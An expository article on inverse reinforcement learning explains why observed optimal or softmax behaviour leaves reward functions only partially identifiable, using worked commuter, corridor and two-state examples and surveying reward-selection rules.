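# Identifying Reward Functions from Observed Behaviour, and What Active Queries Add

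## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. An economist might study workers' choices between job offers to learn their preferences, a health researcher might study doctors' treatment decisions to learn how they weigh risk against benefit, and an engineer might record expert helicopter pilots to try to extract a goal that a machine could then pursue. Kang (2026) gives these as typical cases in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* and points out that the record in each case contains situations, actions and what happened next, but never the reward.

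Ordinary reinforcement learning goes in the other direction, starting with a reward and searching for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse problem is harder in one respect, because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Someone who drives to work every day may enjoy driving, or may only care about getting in early.

### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a formal description of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ and picks an action $a$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. These probabilities, called the *dynamics*, depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A *reward function* $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each step. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes.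 With $\gamma=0.9$, ten points are worth nine if they arrive one step later and about three and a half if ten steps later.

The *environment* consists of the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor. It does not include the reward function, which the learner is trying to infer.

A *trajectory* is one recorded sequence $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

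$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function is the return that the agent can expect from a state if it follows the policy,

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G\mid s_0=s\,\right],$$

and the action value is the same thing for an agent that first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards:

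$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\right].$$

In the last formula, choices depend on $Q$, which adds the immediate reward to expected future rewards. An observer sees, at best, the effect of the sum. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, regard separating the two as the fundamental challenge of the field.

In a toy example, a commuter travels each morning by car, bicycle or bus. The car always arrives early, and the other two always arrive late. The commuter's reward function gives 3 points for driving, 1 for cycling and 0 for taking the bus. Today's choice has no effect on tomorrow, so the three action values differ by exactly the same amounts as the rewards.

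### From a reward to a policy

A reward function alone predicts nothing. The learner also needs a *behavioural model*, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy.

The simplest rule is optimal choice. Let $Q^*$ be the action value for an agent that behaves as well as possible from the next step on:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

An optimal agent only ever takes actions with the highest $Q^*$ in the current state. The commuter drives every day.

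People are not like that. They make mistakes, and they have limited information and limited capacity to think, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark before turning to noisier rules. The common one is softmax choice:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\lambda\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(Q(s,a')/\lambda\right)}.$$

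Every action has some chance of being chosen, and better actions have a higher chance. The number $\lambda>0$ sets the amount of noise. With $\lambda=1$ the commuter drives on 84% of mornings, cycles on 11% and takes the bus on 4%; with $\lambda=3$ the shares are 53%, 27% and 20%. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, softmax choice approaches optimal choice.

Two versions of the formula use different $Q$ functions. In the entropy-regularised version, the agent maximises its return plus a bonus at each step of $\lambda$ times the entropy of its action probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. The matching "soft" $Q$ has $\lambda\log\sum_{a'}\exp(Q(s',a')/\lambda)$ where $Q^*$ has a maximum. The other version, Boltzmann rationality, uses $Q^*$ itself, so the agent plans as though it will choose perfectly from the next step on, even though it will still make errors then. Here, "softmax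 choice" without qualification means the entropy-regularised version.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, see no clear economic reason for people to care about the entropy, or randomness, of their own policies. Economists derive the same softmax formula by assuming that the agent always takes the best option, but that each option carries a private random shock (a headache, a free parking space) that the observer cannot see. Averaging over these shocks yields the formula if they follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the same reward and discount factor give the same action values, policy and trajectory probabilities under both accounts. However long we watched a commuter, we could not tell whether they cycled one Tuesday because they like variety or because they had a private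 reason.

*Misspecification* occurs when the behavioural model or the environment that the learner assumes differs from the true one. It is a separate problem from ambiguity and can occur with or without it.

### Estimating the policy and inverting it

In the IRL problem, an agent with an unknown reward function $R^*$ acts in a known environment. The learner observes the behaviour and, given a behavioural model, has to find $R^*$ or something close enough to it.

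Cao and colleagues split this into an estimation problem and an inversion problem. Estimation means getting from trajectories to the policy, and counting is enough for it:

$$\hat\pi_N(a\mid s)=\frac{\text{number of times the agent took } a \text{ in } s}{\text{number of visits to } s}.$$

If the agent keeps returning to every state, this ratio converges to the true probability as the record grows. After a hundred mornings, the estimated share of the commuter's trips made by car would typically be off by three or four percentage points, and after ten thousand, by less than half a point. The same kind of counting recovers the dynamics, but not the discount factor, which describes how the agent weighs future rewards. Most work assumes a value for it.

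After estimating the policy from counts, the learner must invert it, which means finding the reward functions that would have produced it. More than one can fit, even if the learner knows the policy exactly. For example, an alternative to the commuter's true reward function gives 3 points for arriving early, by any means, and 1 point for cycling. Only the car arrives early, so driving earns 3, cycling 1 and the bus 0, just as under the true reward function. The two functions therefore predict the same shares of car, bicycle and bus under either behavioural model, and would fit a record of ten million mornings equally well.

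This holds far beyond the toy case. The policy and the dynamics together determine the probability of every trajectory, so the reward affects the record only through the policy. Two rewards that produce the same policy therefore give the same probability to any data the learner could collect by watching. Processing the record cannot distinguish them either. Skalse and Abate prove in a short lemma that anything that can be computed from an object inherits all of that object's ambiguity.

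They make the idea precise by treating a data source as a function $f$ that sends each reward function to the data it would produce in unlimited quantity. For passive observation in one environment, $f(R)$ is the policy. A learner who sees $f(R^*)$ can narrow the candidates down to

$$\{R : f(R)=f(R^*)\},$$

the *feasible reward set*, and no further. The reward is *identifiable* from the data source if any two rewards with $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$ differ only in ways that the learner has declared irrelevant. If they can differ in ways that matter, the reward is only partially identifiable.

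Identifiability is thus a property of the map from rewards to data. It depends on the environment, the behavioural model and the kind of data, but not on the algorithm. Most IRL algorithms return a single reward function because they add a principle for selecting one. One early method picks the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, and Rawat and Rust describe the later methods as different principles for choosing among equally good candidates. A unique output is therefore not evidence that the behaviour determined the reward. To shrink the feasible set itself, the learner has to change $f$ (for example, by observing the agent in another environment or asking it questions) or assume more about the reward.

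### How much of the reward is enough

"Recovering the reward" can mean several things. From weak to strong:

- *The same optimal policies in this environment.* A reward of 3 for driving, 1 for the bus and 0 for cycling passes this test. Driving still comes out best, although the reward has the bus and the bicycle the wrong way round.
- *The same ranking of all policies in this environment*, from best to worst by expected return. The reward for arriving early passes, since it gives every policy the same return as the true one.
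- *The same behaviour in every environment*, whatever the dynamics. Here the reward for arriving early fails. If roadworks make the car late and leave the bicycle as the only way to be early, an optimal commuter with the true reward still drives (3 points against 1), while one who wants to be early now cycles (4 points against none).
- *The literal numbers*, 3, 1 and 0.

Optimal behaviour can never reveal the exact reward values, because doubling every reward, or adding five to each, changes no optimal policy in any environment. Softmax behaviour reveals a little more. A learner that knows $\lambda$ can detect doubled rewards, because the commuter would drive on 98% of mornings instead of 84%, but it still cannot detect an added constant.

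Even the weakest grade is not guaranteed. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the one the learner observed. It is therefore consistent with a commuter who drives every day, but a machine that maximised it would have no reason to drive rather than take the bus.

The grade a learner needs depends on how the reward will be used. Let $g(R)$ be what the learner wants to compute from the reward. In the notation above, the ambiguity of the data doesn't matter for this use if $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$ always implies $g(R_1)=g(R_2)$.

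A learner can imitate an expert without identifying the expert's reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, and they said that it might never recover that reward. To copy the expert in the same environment, a learner could skip inferring a reward and use the policy estimated from the expert's behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and used it to recommend routes, which improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. For that purpose, it presumably matters little whether the fitted reward matches what travellers care about, so long as the recommendations are good.

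The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when their circumstances do, so a rule estimated under the old circumstances is a poor guide to behaviour under the new ones. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that researchers could not tell directly from past behaviour what a cut would do. Instead, they estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed how owners would behave under others. In their model, a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such a forecast can still be wrong, because two rewards that fit the old data equally well can disagree under the new conditions, as they do for the commuter when the roadworks begin. But the forecaster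 only needs them to agree under the planned change, not in every conceivable environment.

Learning what a person values is the most demanding use, and it is the one that Skalse and Abate mainly have in mind. They write that the inferred preferences must then capture the person's true intentions as faithfully as possible. The reward must reflect how the commuter would rank even the options that never get chosen, so having the same optimal policies is not enough. If a machine is to act on the inferred reward in situations the person never faced, that reward must also remain accurate across environments. The exact reward values are probably unnecessary. A doctor's trade-off between risk and benefit, for example, is a ratio of differences in reward, which does not depend on the scale's unit or zero point.

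### Where the question came from

Control engineers were the first to study this problem. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and its constraints, worked back to the criterion or criteria that the policy optimises, and found solutions in some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman posed the problem in the form that lasted, which is to find *all* the performance criteria for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs.

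Others soon applied the idea to people. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, took existing mathematical models of human operators in tracking tasks and tried to compute what the operators were optimising. Because any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some loss function, they restricted the admissible criteria before they began. Their data were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the hypothesis that operators optimise something. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, later worked out when two criteria give the same optimal control law under fixed dynamics, which is in effect the identifiability question.

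Econometricians reached the same conclusion separately. Their dynamic discrete choice models describe people who choose repeatedly from a short list of options, taking the future into account, and the aim is to estimate the preferences behind those choices. Rust (1994), in *Structural estimation of Markov decision processes*, was among the first to show that choices do not determine those preferences without further restrictions.

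In machine learning, the problem dates from *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) wanted to use it to learn tasks from experts and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising. They first characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then derived algorithms.

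## Rewards that optimal behaviour cannot tell apart

An agent that always acts optimally is the simplest to analyse. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions fit such an agent when the learner knows its entire policy and the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state. This feasible reward set consists of the solutions to a list of linear inequalities, and the learner can write down every inequality in the list.

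### The Ng–Russell condition

Suppose there are $d$ states, and write the reward as a column of $d$ numbers, $R$. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the $d\times d$ matrix whose row $s$ lists the probabilities of the next state after the agent takes $a$ in $s$. Let $P_\pi$ be the matching matrix for an agent that follows its policy $\pi$. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so

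$$V^\pi=R+\gamma P_\pi V^\pi,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V^\pi=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is less than 1.

A policy is optimal exactly when the agent cannot gain, in any state, by taking a different action once and then going back to the policy. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from this fact. The agent collects $R(s)$ in state $s$ whatever it does, so only the next state matters for the comparison, and optimality means that $P_\pi V^\pi\ge P_aV^\pi$ in every row and for every action $a$. Substituting the formula for $V^\pi$ gives

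$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every action }a.$$

The learner knows everything in this expression except $R$. Each state contributes one inequality for each action the agent could have taken there but didn't. Each inequality restricts the reward vector to one side of a plane through the origin. The rewards that satisfy every inequality form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two rewards in the set is also in it. The set is unbounded, because doubling a reward that fits gives another that fits. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put a lower and an upper limit on the reward of each state, which turns the set into a convex polytope, a bounded solid with flat faces.

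The polytope always contains the constant rewards within those limits. If every state has reward $c$, every policy has value $c/(1-\gamma)$ from every state, and all the inequalities reduce to $0\ge 0$. This holds in any environment and for any observed policy, so the inequalities cannot narrow the set to a single reward.

### A corridor with three states

Take three states in a line, z–y–x. The agent can stay where it is or move to an adjacent state, and $\gamma=0.9$. It always walks to x and stays there. Suppose the learner already knows that $R(z)=0$ and $R(x)=10$, and wants to find $R(y)$. Under the observed policy,

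$$V(x)=\frac{10}{1-0.9}=100,\qquad V(y)=R(y)+90,\qquad V(z)=0.9\,R(y)+81.$$

At x the agent stays when it could step back to y, so $V(x)\ge V(y)$, which gives $R(y)\le 10$. At y it moves to x when it could stay, which gives the same inequality. It could also have gone back to z, but that comparison only gives $R(y)\le 21.1$. At z it moves to y when it could stay, so $V(y)\ge V(z)$, which gives $R(y)\ge-90$. The observed behaviour is therefore optimal for any $R(y)$ from $-90$ to $10$.

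State y could be as good as x, or so bad that one visit cancels the reward from nine visits to x. The agent would cross y in either case, because it only has to do so once and can then collect the reward at x forever.

The candidates imply different optimal behaviour once the corridor changes. Suppose a wall goes up between y and x while the agent is at y. If $R(y)=5$, the agent should stay, for a return of 50 against 5 for moving to z. If $R(y)=-5$, it should leave, for a return of -5 against -50 for staying.

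### Representational and experimental unidentifiability

Amin and Singh trace the ambiguity to three causes. A constant reward fits any behaviour, shifting or rescaling a reward leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, and one environment may not distinguish two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in another. They call the ambiguity from the first two causes *representational unidentifiability* and the ambiguity from the choice of environment *experimental unidentifiability*.

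To make the split precise, Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount factor. Any reward $R$ is equivalent to $\alpha R+c$ when $\alpha>0$, because adding a constant leaves the left-hand side of the Ng–Russell condition unchanged and multiplying by a positive number does not change its sign. They also prove that no other rewards are equivalent to $R$. To compare two rewards, they subtract each reward's lowest value and divide by its range, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The rewards are equivalent exactly when the results match.

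They regard shifts and scales as harmless because an agent that plans with any reward in the equivalence class will choose well by the true reward, in the old environment and in every new one. An added constant gives the agent the same extra reward whatever it does, and a change of scale is like counting in cents instead of dollars.

Constant rewards need a different argument, because they are equivalent only to each other. However many environments a learner watches an agent in, it cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything. An indifferent agent may do anything, including exactly what an agent with preferences would do, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would have to misjudge some agents that do have preferences. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to find the right equivalence class only when the true reward is not constant. If it is constant,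 the algorithm may return anything. In effect they assume that the agent has some preference, which seems a fair assumption about most agents that anyone would study.

The scale of a reward matters once it is added to another reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) adds a known reward for the current task to the person's unknown one. In the paper's example, the known part rewards completing a parallel park and the unknown part covers courtesy towards pedestrians and other drivers. Doubling the unknown part changes what a driver does when courtesy and parking conflict. In this setting, two rewards are equivalent only if they differ by a constant, and Amin and colleagues describe only that remaining ambiguity as "of no real consequence".

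Fixing $R(z)=0$ and $R(x)=10$ in the corridor had already removed the shift, the scale and the constant rewards. No two values of $R(y)$ between $-90$ and $10$ are behaviourally equivalent, so the ambiguity over the whole interval is experimental unidentifiability. Amin and Singh give a larger example with the same structure, in which an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second square, y, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path allows. They show that observing the agent in other environments can remove this kind of ambiguity.

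### What recordings leave out

A learner that has only recorded trajectories doesn't know the full policy, because it can't see what the agent would do in states it never visits. Suppose the agent in the corridor always starts at y. The record is then y, x, x, x and so on, however long it gets. The lower limit of $-90$ on $R(y)$ came from the agent's choice at z, which this record doesn't include, so every $R(y)$ from whatever minimum the learner has imposed up to 10 fits.

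Under Amin and Singh's definition, a reward fits a trajectory if it makes optimal some complete policy that agrees with the observed actions. The feasible set is then a union of polytopes, one for each way of filling in the unseen actions, and only one of these polytopes corresponds to the agent's actual policy. The trajectory can still constrain the rewards of unvisited states. The agent at y could have gone to z and did not, so if $R(z)$ were unknown too, we could still infer that it is at most 10, but we would have no lower bound.

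An optimal agent avoids bad states if it can, so its behaviour tends to leave the least evidence about the states it dislikes. Amin and colleagues point out that assuming access to a full policy can be unrealistic when some states are unreachable from the start.

### The same best policy, a different ranking

So far the reward has depended only on the state. Skalse and Abate let it depend on the action and the next state as well, which makes the feasible set much larger. They prove that two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ have the same optimal policies exactly when they differ by what they call an *optimality-preserving transformation*. This means that there is some function $\psi$, with one number for each state, such that

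$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s,a,S')+\gamma\,\psi(S')\right]\;\le\;\psi(s),$$

with equality for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$ and for no others. Here $S'$ is the random next state.

The formula can be read as a recipe for building rewards that fit. Choose any numbers you like for $\psi$, which will be the values of the states under the new reward. Set the expected reward of each optimal action so that the two sides balance exactly, then give every other action anything lower. With $\psi=0$ everywhere, for example, the optimal actions must pay 0 on average and the rest can pay any negative amounts. A reward of 0 for each step towards x and for staying there, and $-1$ for anything else, fits the corridor perfectly. It would fit just as well if the agent loved y and merely liked x a little more. (Potential shaping, which adds the discounted next-state value minus the current-state value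 of some function of the state, changes $\psi$ but not how far each inferior action falls short.)

Skalse and Abate's "no others" requires an agent that reveals all of its optimal actions when there is a tie. They prove that if it doesn't, its behaviour doesn't determine even which policies are optimal. A commuter who likes the car and the bicycle equally but always drives looks just like one who prefers the car. The requirement also explains why constant rewards are always feasible for Ng and Russell but usually not here, since an indifferent agent that revealed all of its optimal actions would eventually take every available action. In the corridor, though, ruling out ties removes only the two end points, $-90$ and $10$.

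Optimal behaviour does not reveal how the inferior policies compare. Skalse and Abate prove that, whatever the dynamics and discount factor, some pair of rewards has the same optimal policies but ranks the other policies differently. The only exception is an environment with one state and two actions. There, policies differ only in how often they take the better action, so knowing which action is better is enough to rank them. With a third action, the learner cannot tell the second-best action from the worst. With a second state, it would need to know how bad a mistake in one state is relative to a mistake in the other.

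In a few special cases, optimal behaviour also determines the ranking of policies in larger environments. If a one-state problem has three actions and the agent shows that two of them are optimal, the third must be the worst, which fixes the ranking. If every action is optimal in every state, all policies tie. Skalse and Abate consider such cases marginal and expect that two rewards with the same optimal policies can often produce very different rankings.

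An agent's ranking of policies it never follows matters when its best option disappears. In the walled corridor, the agent had to choose between staying at y for ever and retreating to z. Both policies were inferior before the wall went up, so its earlier behaviour did not show which it preferred.

### Rules for choosing one reward

The widest-margin rule for picking one reward from the feasible set comes from Ng and Russell. In Amin and Singh's notation, the learner maximises

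$$\sum_s\Big(\min_{a\ne\pi(s)}\big[(P_\pi-P_a)V^\pi\big](s)\;-\;\lambda\,|R(s)|\Big).$$

The first term is the margin in state $s$, which is how much higher the next state's value is under the observed action than under the second-best action. The second is a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in most states, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the noise in softmax choice.) The problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, but lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the original algorithm as not very practical, though an important first step.

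The rule is meant to find the reward that best explains the behaviour, but in the corridor it can select one that only just explains the first step. With $R(z)=0$ and $R(x)=10$ fixed as before, the margins are $10-R(y)$ at both x and y, and $9+0.1R(y)$ at z. They add up to $29-1.9R(y)$, so without a penalty the rule sets $R(y)$ to its lowest allowed value, $-90$. The margin at z is then zero, which means the agent would lose nothing by staying at z for ever.

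A penalty with $\lambda$ below 1.9 leaves the choice at $-90$, and one with $\lambda$ above 1.9 makes it jump to 0. The agent's behaviour gives no evidence about which $\lambda$ is right.

Amin and Singh tested the margin rule on simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They gave the learner the agent's full policy in a single maze, tried 100 random mazes with a range of penalties, and measured the error at the worst-judged square. Even the best combination was off by more than 5, while a learner that ignored the agent and guessed 5 for every square would have been off by exactly 5. The rule therefore did very poorly at finding out what the agent values. The measure is harsh, though, because it depends on a single square, and a reward that scores badly could still produce good behaviour in the same maze.

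A more cautious rule starts from what the learner wants to do with the reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define a loss $L(r,x)$, which measures how badly a decision $x$ would turn out if the true reward were $r$. The learner then takes the decision whose worst case over the feasible set is least bad:

$$\hat x\in\arg\min_{x}\;\max_{r\ \text{feasible}}\;L(r,x).$$

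The worst-case loss of that decision measures how uninformative the data are for this use. In the original corridor, a learner that only has to act well can copy the agent, and its worst-case loss is zero. If it has to estimate $R(y)$, the robust answer is the midpoint, $-40$, which could be off by as much as 50. In the walled corridor, leaving y loses at most 90 compared with the best choice, while staying could lose 810, so leaving is safer.

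Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the rule with a simulated person, Alice, who cares about the objects she passes on a road. The learner had six pieces of feedback (one demonstration and five comparisons) and had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true figure was 0.39. The feedback was consistent with anything from $-0.62$ to $1.02$, so the robust estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set would have had a worst-case error twice as large. The robust estimate was close, but because the range includes zero, the feedback did not determine which policy Alice preferred.

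Lazzati and Metelli show that if the learner has to output a reward, the most robust choice may lie outside the feasible set. The learner then outputs a reward known to be false, because it is never too far from any of the candidates. A single extreme candidate can also determine the robust choice. The advice to leave y depends largely on the possibility that $R(y)$ is close to $-90$, however implausible that might be.

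Averaging is a compromise between picking one candidate reward and planning for the worst one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, choose the policy with the smallest average loss over the feasible set. Because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward, this is equivalent to planning with the average reward, or *centroid*. The average only exists over a bounded region, so someone has to choose the region. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the obvious choice, weighting all rewards between $-1$ and $1$ equally, is not neutral, since in some environments one policy is optimal for a larger share of the rewards than another. They construct a different region, which limits the values of states and the shortfalls of inferior actions, in which every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share of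 the rewards.

For an optimal expert with a deterministic policy, the centroid of this region, after shifting and scaling, assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 to any other action there. In states without data, the algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions. The learner can compute these rewards without knowing the dynamics. They follow the same construction as Skalse and Abate's, with $\psi=1/(1-\gamma)$ in the visited states.

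Lazzati and Metelli prove that a learner that plans with the centroid in the original environment gets a policy that is also optimal under the true reward. Planning with the centroid in a new environment tends to produce a policy that repeats the expert's actions. They tested this on a grid by reversing the direction in which each arrow key moved the agent, and the resulting policies repeated the expert's key presses as far as they could. In the walled corridor, an agent at y that maximised the centroid would walk into the wall for ever, because each attempt to reach x would earn it a point.

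### What a selection rule can justify

The rule for choosing a reward matters little for imitating the agent in the environment where the learner watched it, provided that the rule avoids rewards under which several actions tie for best, such as a constant reward.

The rules give different recommendations in a new environment. With the wall in place, the midpoint and the margin rule without a penalty both recommend leaving y. With a strong penalty, the margin rule sets $R(y)$ and $R(z)$ to 0, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. The centroid recommends pushing at the wall. If the true $R(y)$ is 5, the agent itself would stay at y. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, when rewards may depend on the next state, for any change in the dynamics, however small, there are two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well but have different optimal policies after the change.

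So a rule can justify a decision, given its assumptions, but it adds no evidence about the agent. For the centroid, Lazzati and Metelli say explicitly that they do not assume the expert's reward was drawn from their distribution, which they use only to give each policy equal weight. The robust rule's guarantee covers only the loss from a decision, and it can be too weak to be useful.

This changes if the learner has independent grounds for its assumption. Someone who hid food in a few squares of a maze knows that most squares are worth nothing to the mouse, so a penalty on non-zero rewards expresses a fact about the maze. The conclusion is as well supported as that fact, which the learner could not have discovered by watching the mouse.

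## Rewards that noisy behaviour cannot tell apart

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more than one that never does. A commuter who drives every day shows that the car is best, but nothing about how the bicycle compares with the bus. A commuter who follows the softmax rule uses all three, and the frequencies show how far apart they are. Dividing one softmax probability by another in the same state and taking logarithms gives

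$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

With $\lambda=1$, a softmax commuter who drives 84% of the time, cycles 11% and takes the bus 4% must value driving 2 points above cycling, and cycling 1 point above the bus. The learner can solve for these differences because softmax choice probabilities depend on them. If the commuter always chose the best option, the learner could infer only that the reward for driving is at least as high as the reward for each alternative.

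The learner's evidence comes from the agent's mistakes, so an agent that makes fewer of them is harder to learn about. With $\lambda=0.1$, the commuter would cycle about once in 500 million mornings and take the bus once in ten trillion. Even with $\lambda=1$, the commuter would take the bus only about four times in a hundred mornings, and the estimated gap between the bicycle and the bus would typically be off by more than half a point. More data would shrink that error, so from here on we assume that the learner knows the policy exactly.

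The learner also needs to know $\lambda$, because doubling both $\lambda$ and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Behaviour therefore determines rewards only relative to the noise. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting $\lambda=1$ and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

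A more serious problem remains because the equation gives differences in $Q$, which mix immediate and future rewards except in one-step problems like the commuter's.

### Two kinds of noisy agent

Both versions of the softmax formula give every action some probability, but they can differ in which action is most likely. Suppose a walker can take a path through a wood, which is worth 1 point and has only one way onward, or a road to a square, which is worth nothing but leads to four equally good streets. The walk ends after that. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, a Boltzmann-rational walker compares 1 with 0 and takes the wood 73% of the time. An entropy-regularised walker also gets a bonus for varying its choice at the square, worth $\log 4\approx1.39$ on arrival and 1.25 after discounting. It compares 1 with 1.25 and takes the wood only 44% of the time.

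Skalse and Abate call the entropy-regularised agent's behaviour a *maximum-causal-entropy* policy and suggest that it may be a plausible model of people who avoid plans that are easy to get wrong. A traveller might prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because one missed connection would make the faster route slower. A Boltzmann-rational agent ignores its own future mistakes, so it has no such preference.

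### The free function

Take a reward $r(s,a)$ that depends on the state and the action. For an entropy-regularised agent, the soft value of a state is

$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_{b}\exp\left(Q(s,b)/\lambda\right).$$

This is the logarithm of the denominator in the softmax formula, multiplied by $\lambda$. The formula therefore simplifies to $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Since $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, rearranging gives

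$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

The learner knows everything on the right except $V$. One might hope that the policy also restricts $V$, since only some value functions might be compatible with the way the agent behaves. Cao and colleagues prove that it does not. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the agent's policy is exactly $\pi$ if its reward is

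$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

To check this, suppose for a moment that $v$ is the soft value under this reward. The action value is then $r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$, which equals $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Putting this into the definition of the soft value gives

$$\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\lambda}=v(s),$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ satisfies the equation that the soft value has to satisfy. That equation has only one solution, since discounting shrinks any gap between two candidate solutions until nothing is left of it. Hence $v$ really is the soft value, and $\exp((Q-v)/\lambda)$ gives back $\pi$.

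The policy therefore contains no information about the value function. Each choice of $v$ gives one reward that fits the policy, and no other rewards fit. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the same steps lead to the same formula, except that $\pi(a\mid s)$ is divided by the probability of the most likely action in $s$.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ numbers. The policy determines $k-1$ independent numbers per state, since the last probability follows from the others. That leaves $nk-n(k-1)=n$ numbers free. In a grid with 100 squares and four actions, the learner can work out 300 of the 400 numbers if it is given the other 100. One of the free numbers is harmless, because a constant $v$ only adds the same amount to every reward.

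The simplest choice is $v=0$, which makes the reward equal to $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. For the commuter, this gives $-0.17$ for driving, $-2.17$ for cycling and $-3.17$ for the bus, which are the true rewards minus 3.17. In a problem with only one state, $v$ can only add a constant.

Some algorithms choose $v$ implicitly. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods use a formula for trajectory probability that in effect treats the value function as constant, which is right for a short-sighted agent that considers only immediate rewards. Kang shows that adversarial IRL, a popular neural method, ideally learns $\log\pi$ as its score. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from an imitator's, but at that point the classifier has learned only the expert's action probabilities. Splitting the score into a reward and a value requires further assumptions.

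### Two states and a deposit

A small example shows how different the candidates can be. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, and suppose the agent chooses each action half the time in both states. Then $\log\pi=\log 0.5\approx-0.693$ for every action in both states.

| Reward for | $v(A)=0,\ v(B)=0$ | $v(A)=0,\ v(B)=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| staying at A | $-0.693$ | $-0.693$ |
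| switching from A to B | $-0.693$ | $-9.693$ |
| staying at B | $-0.693$ | $0.307$ |
| switching from B to A | $-0.693$ | $9.307$ |

Under the flat reward, where $v$ is zero, the agent is indifferent between its actions and chooses each with equal probability. Compared with the flat reward, the reward with $v(B)=10$ gives the agent 9 less for entering B, 1 more for every step it stays there, and 10 more for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 at the next step is worth exactly 9 now, so the agent neither gains nor loses overall by entering B or leaving it. It therefore still chooses each action with equal probability, even though the immediate rewards differ widely.

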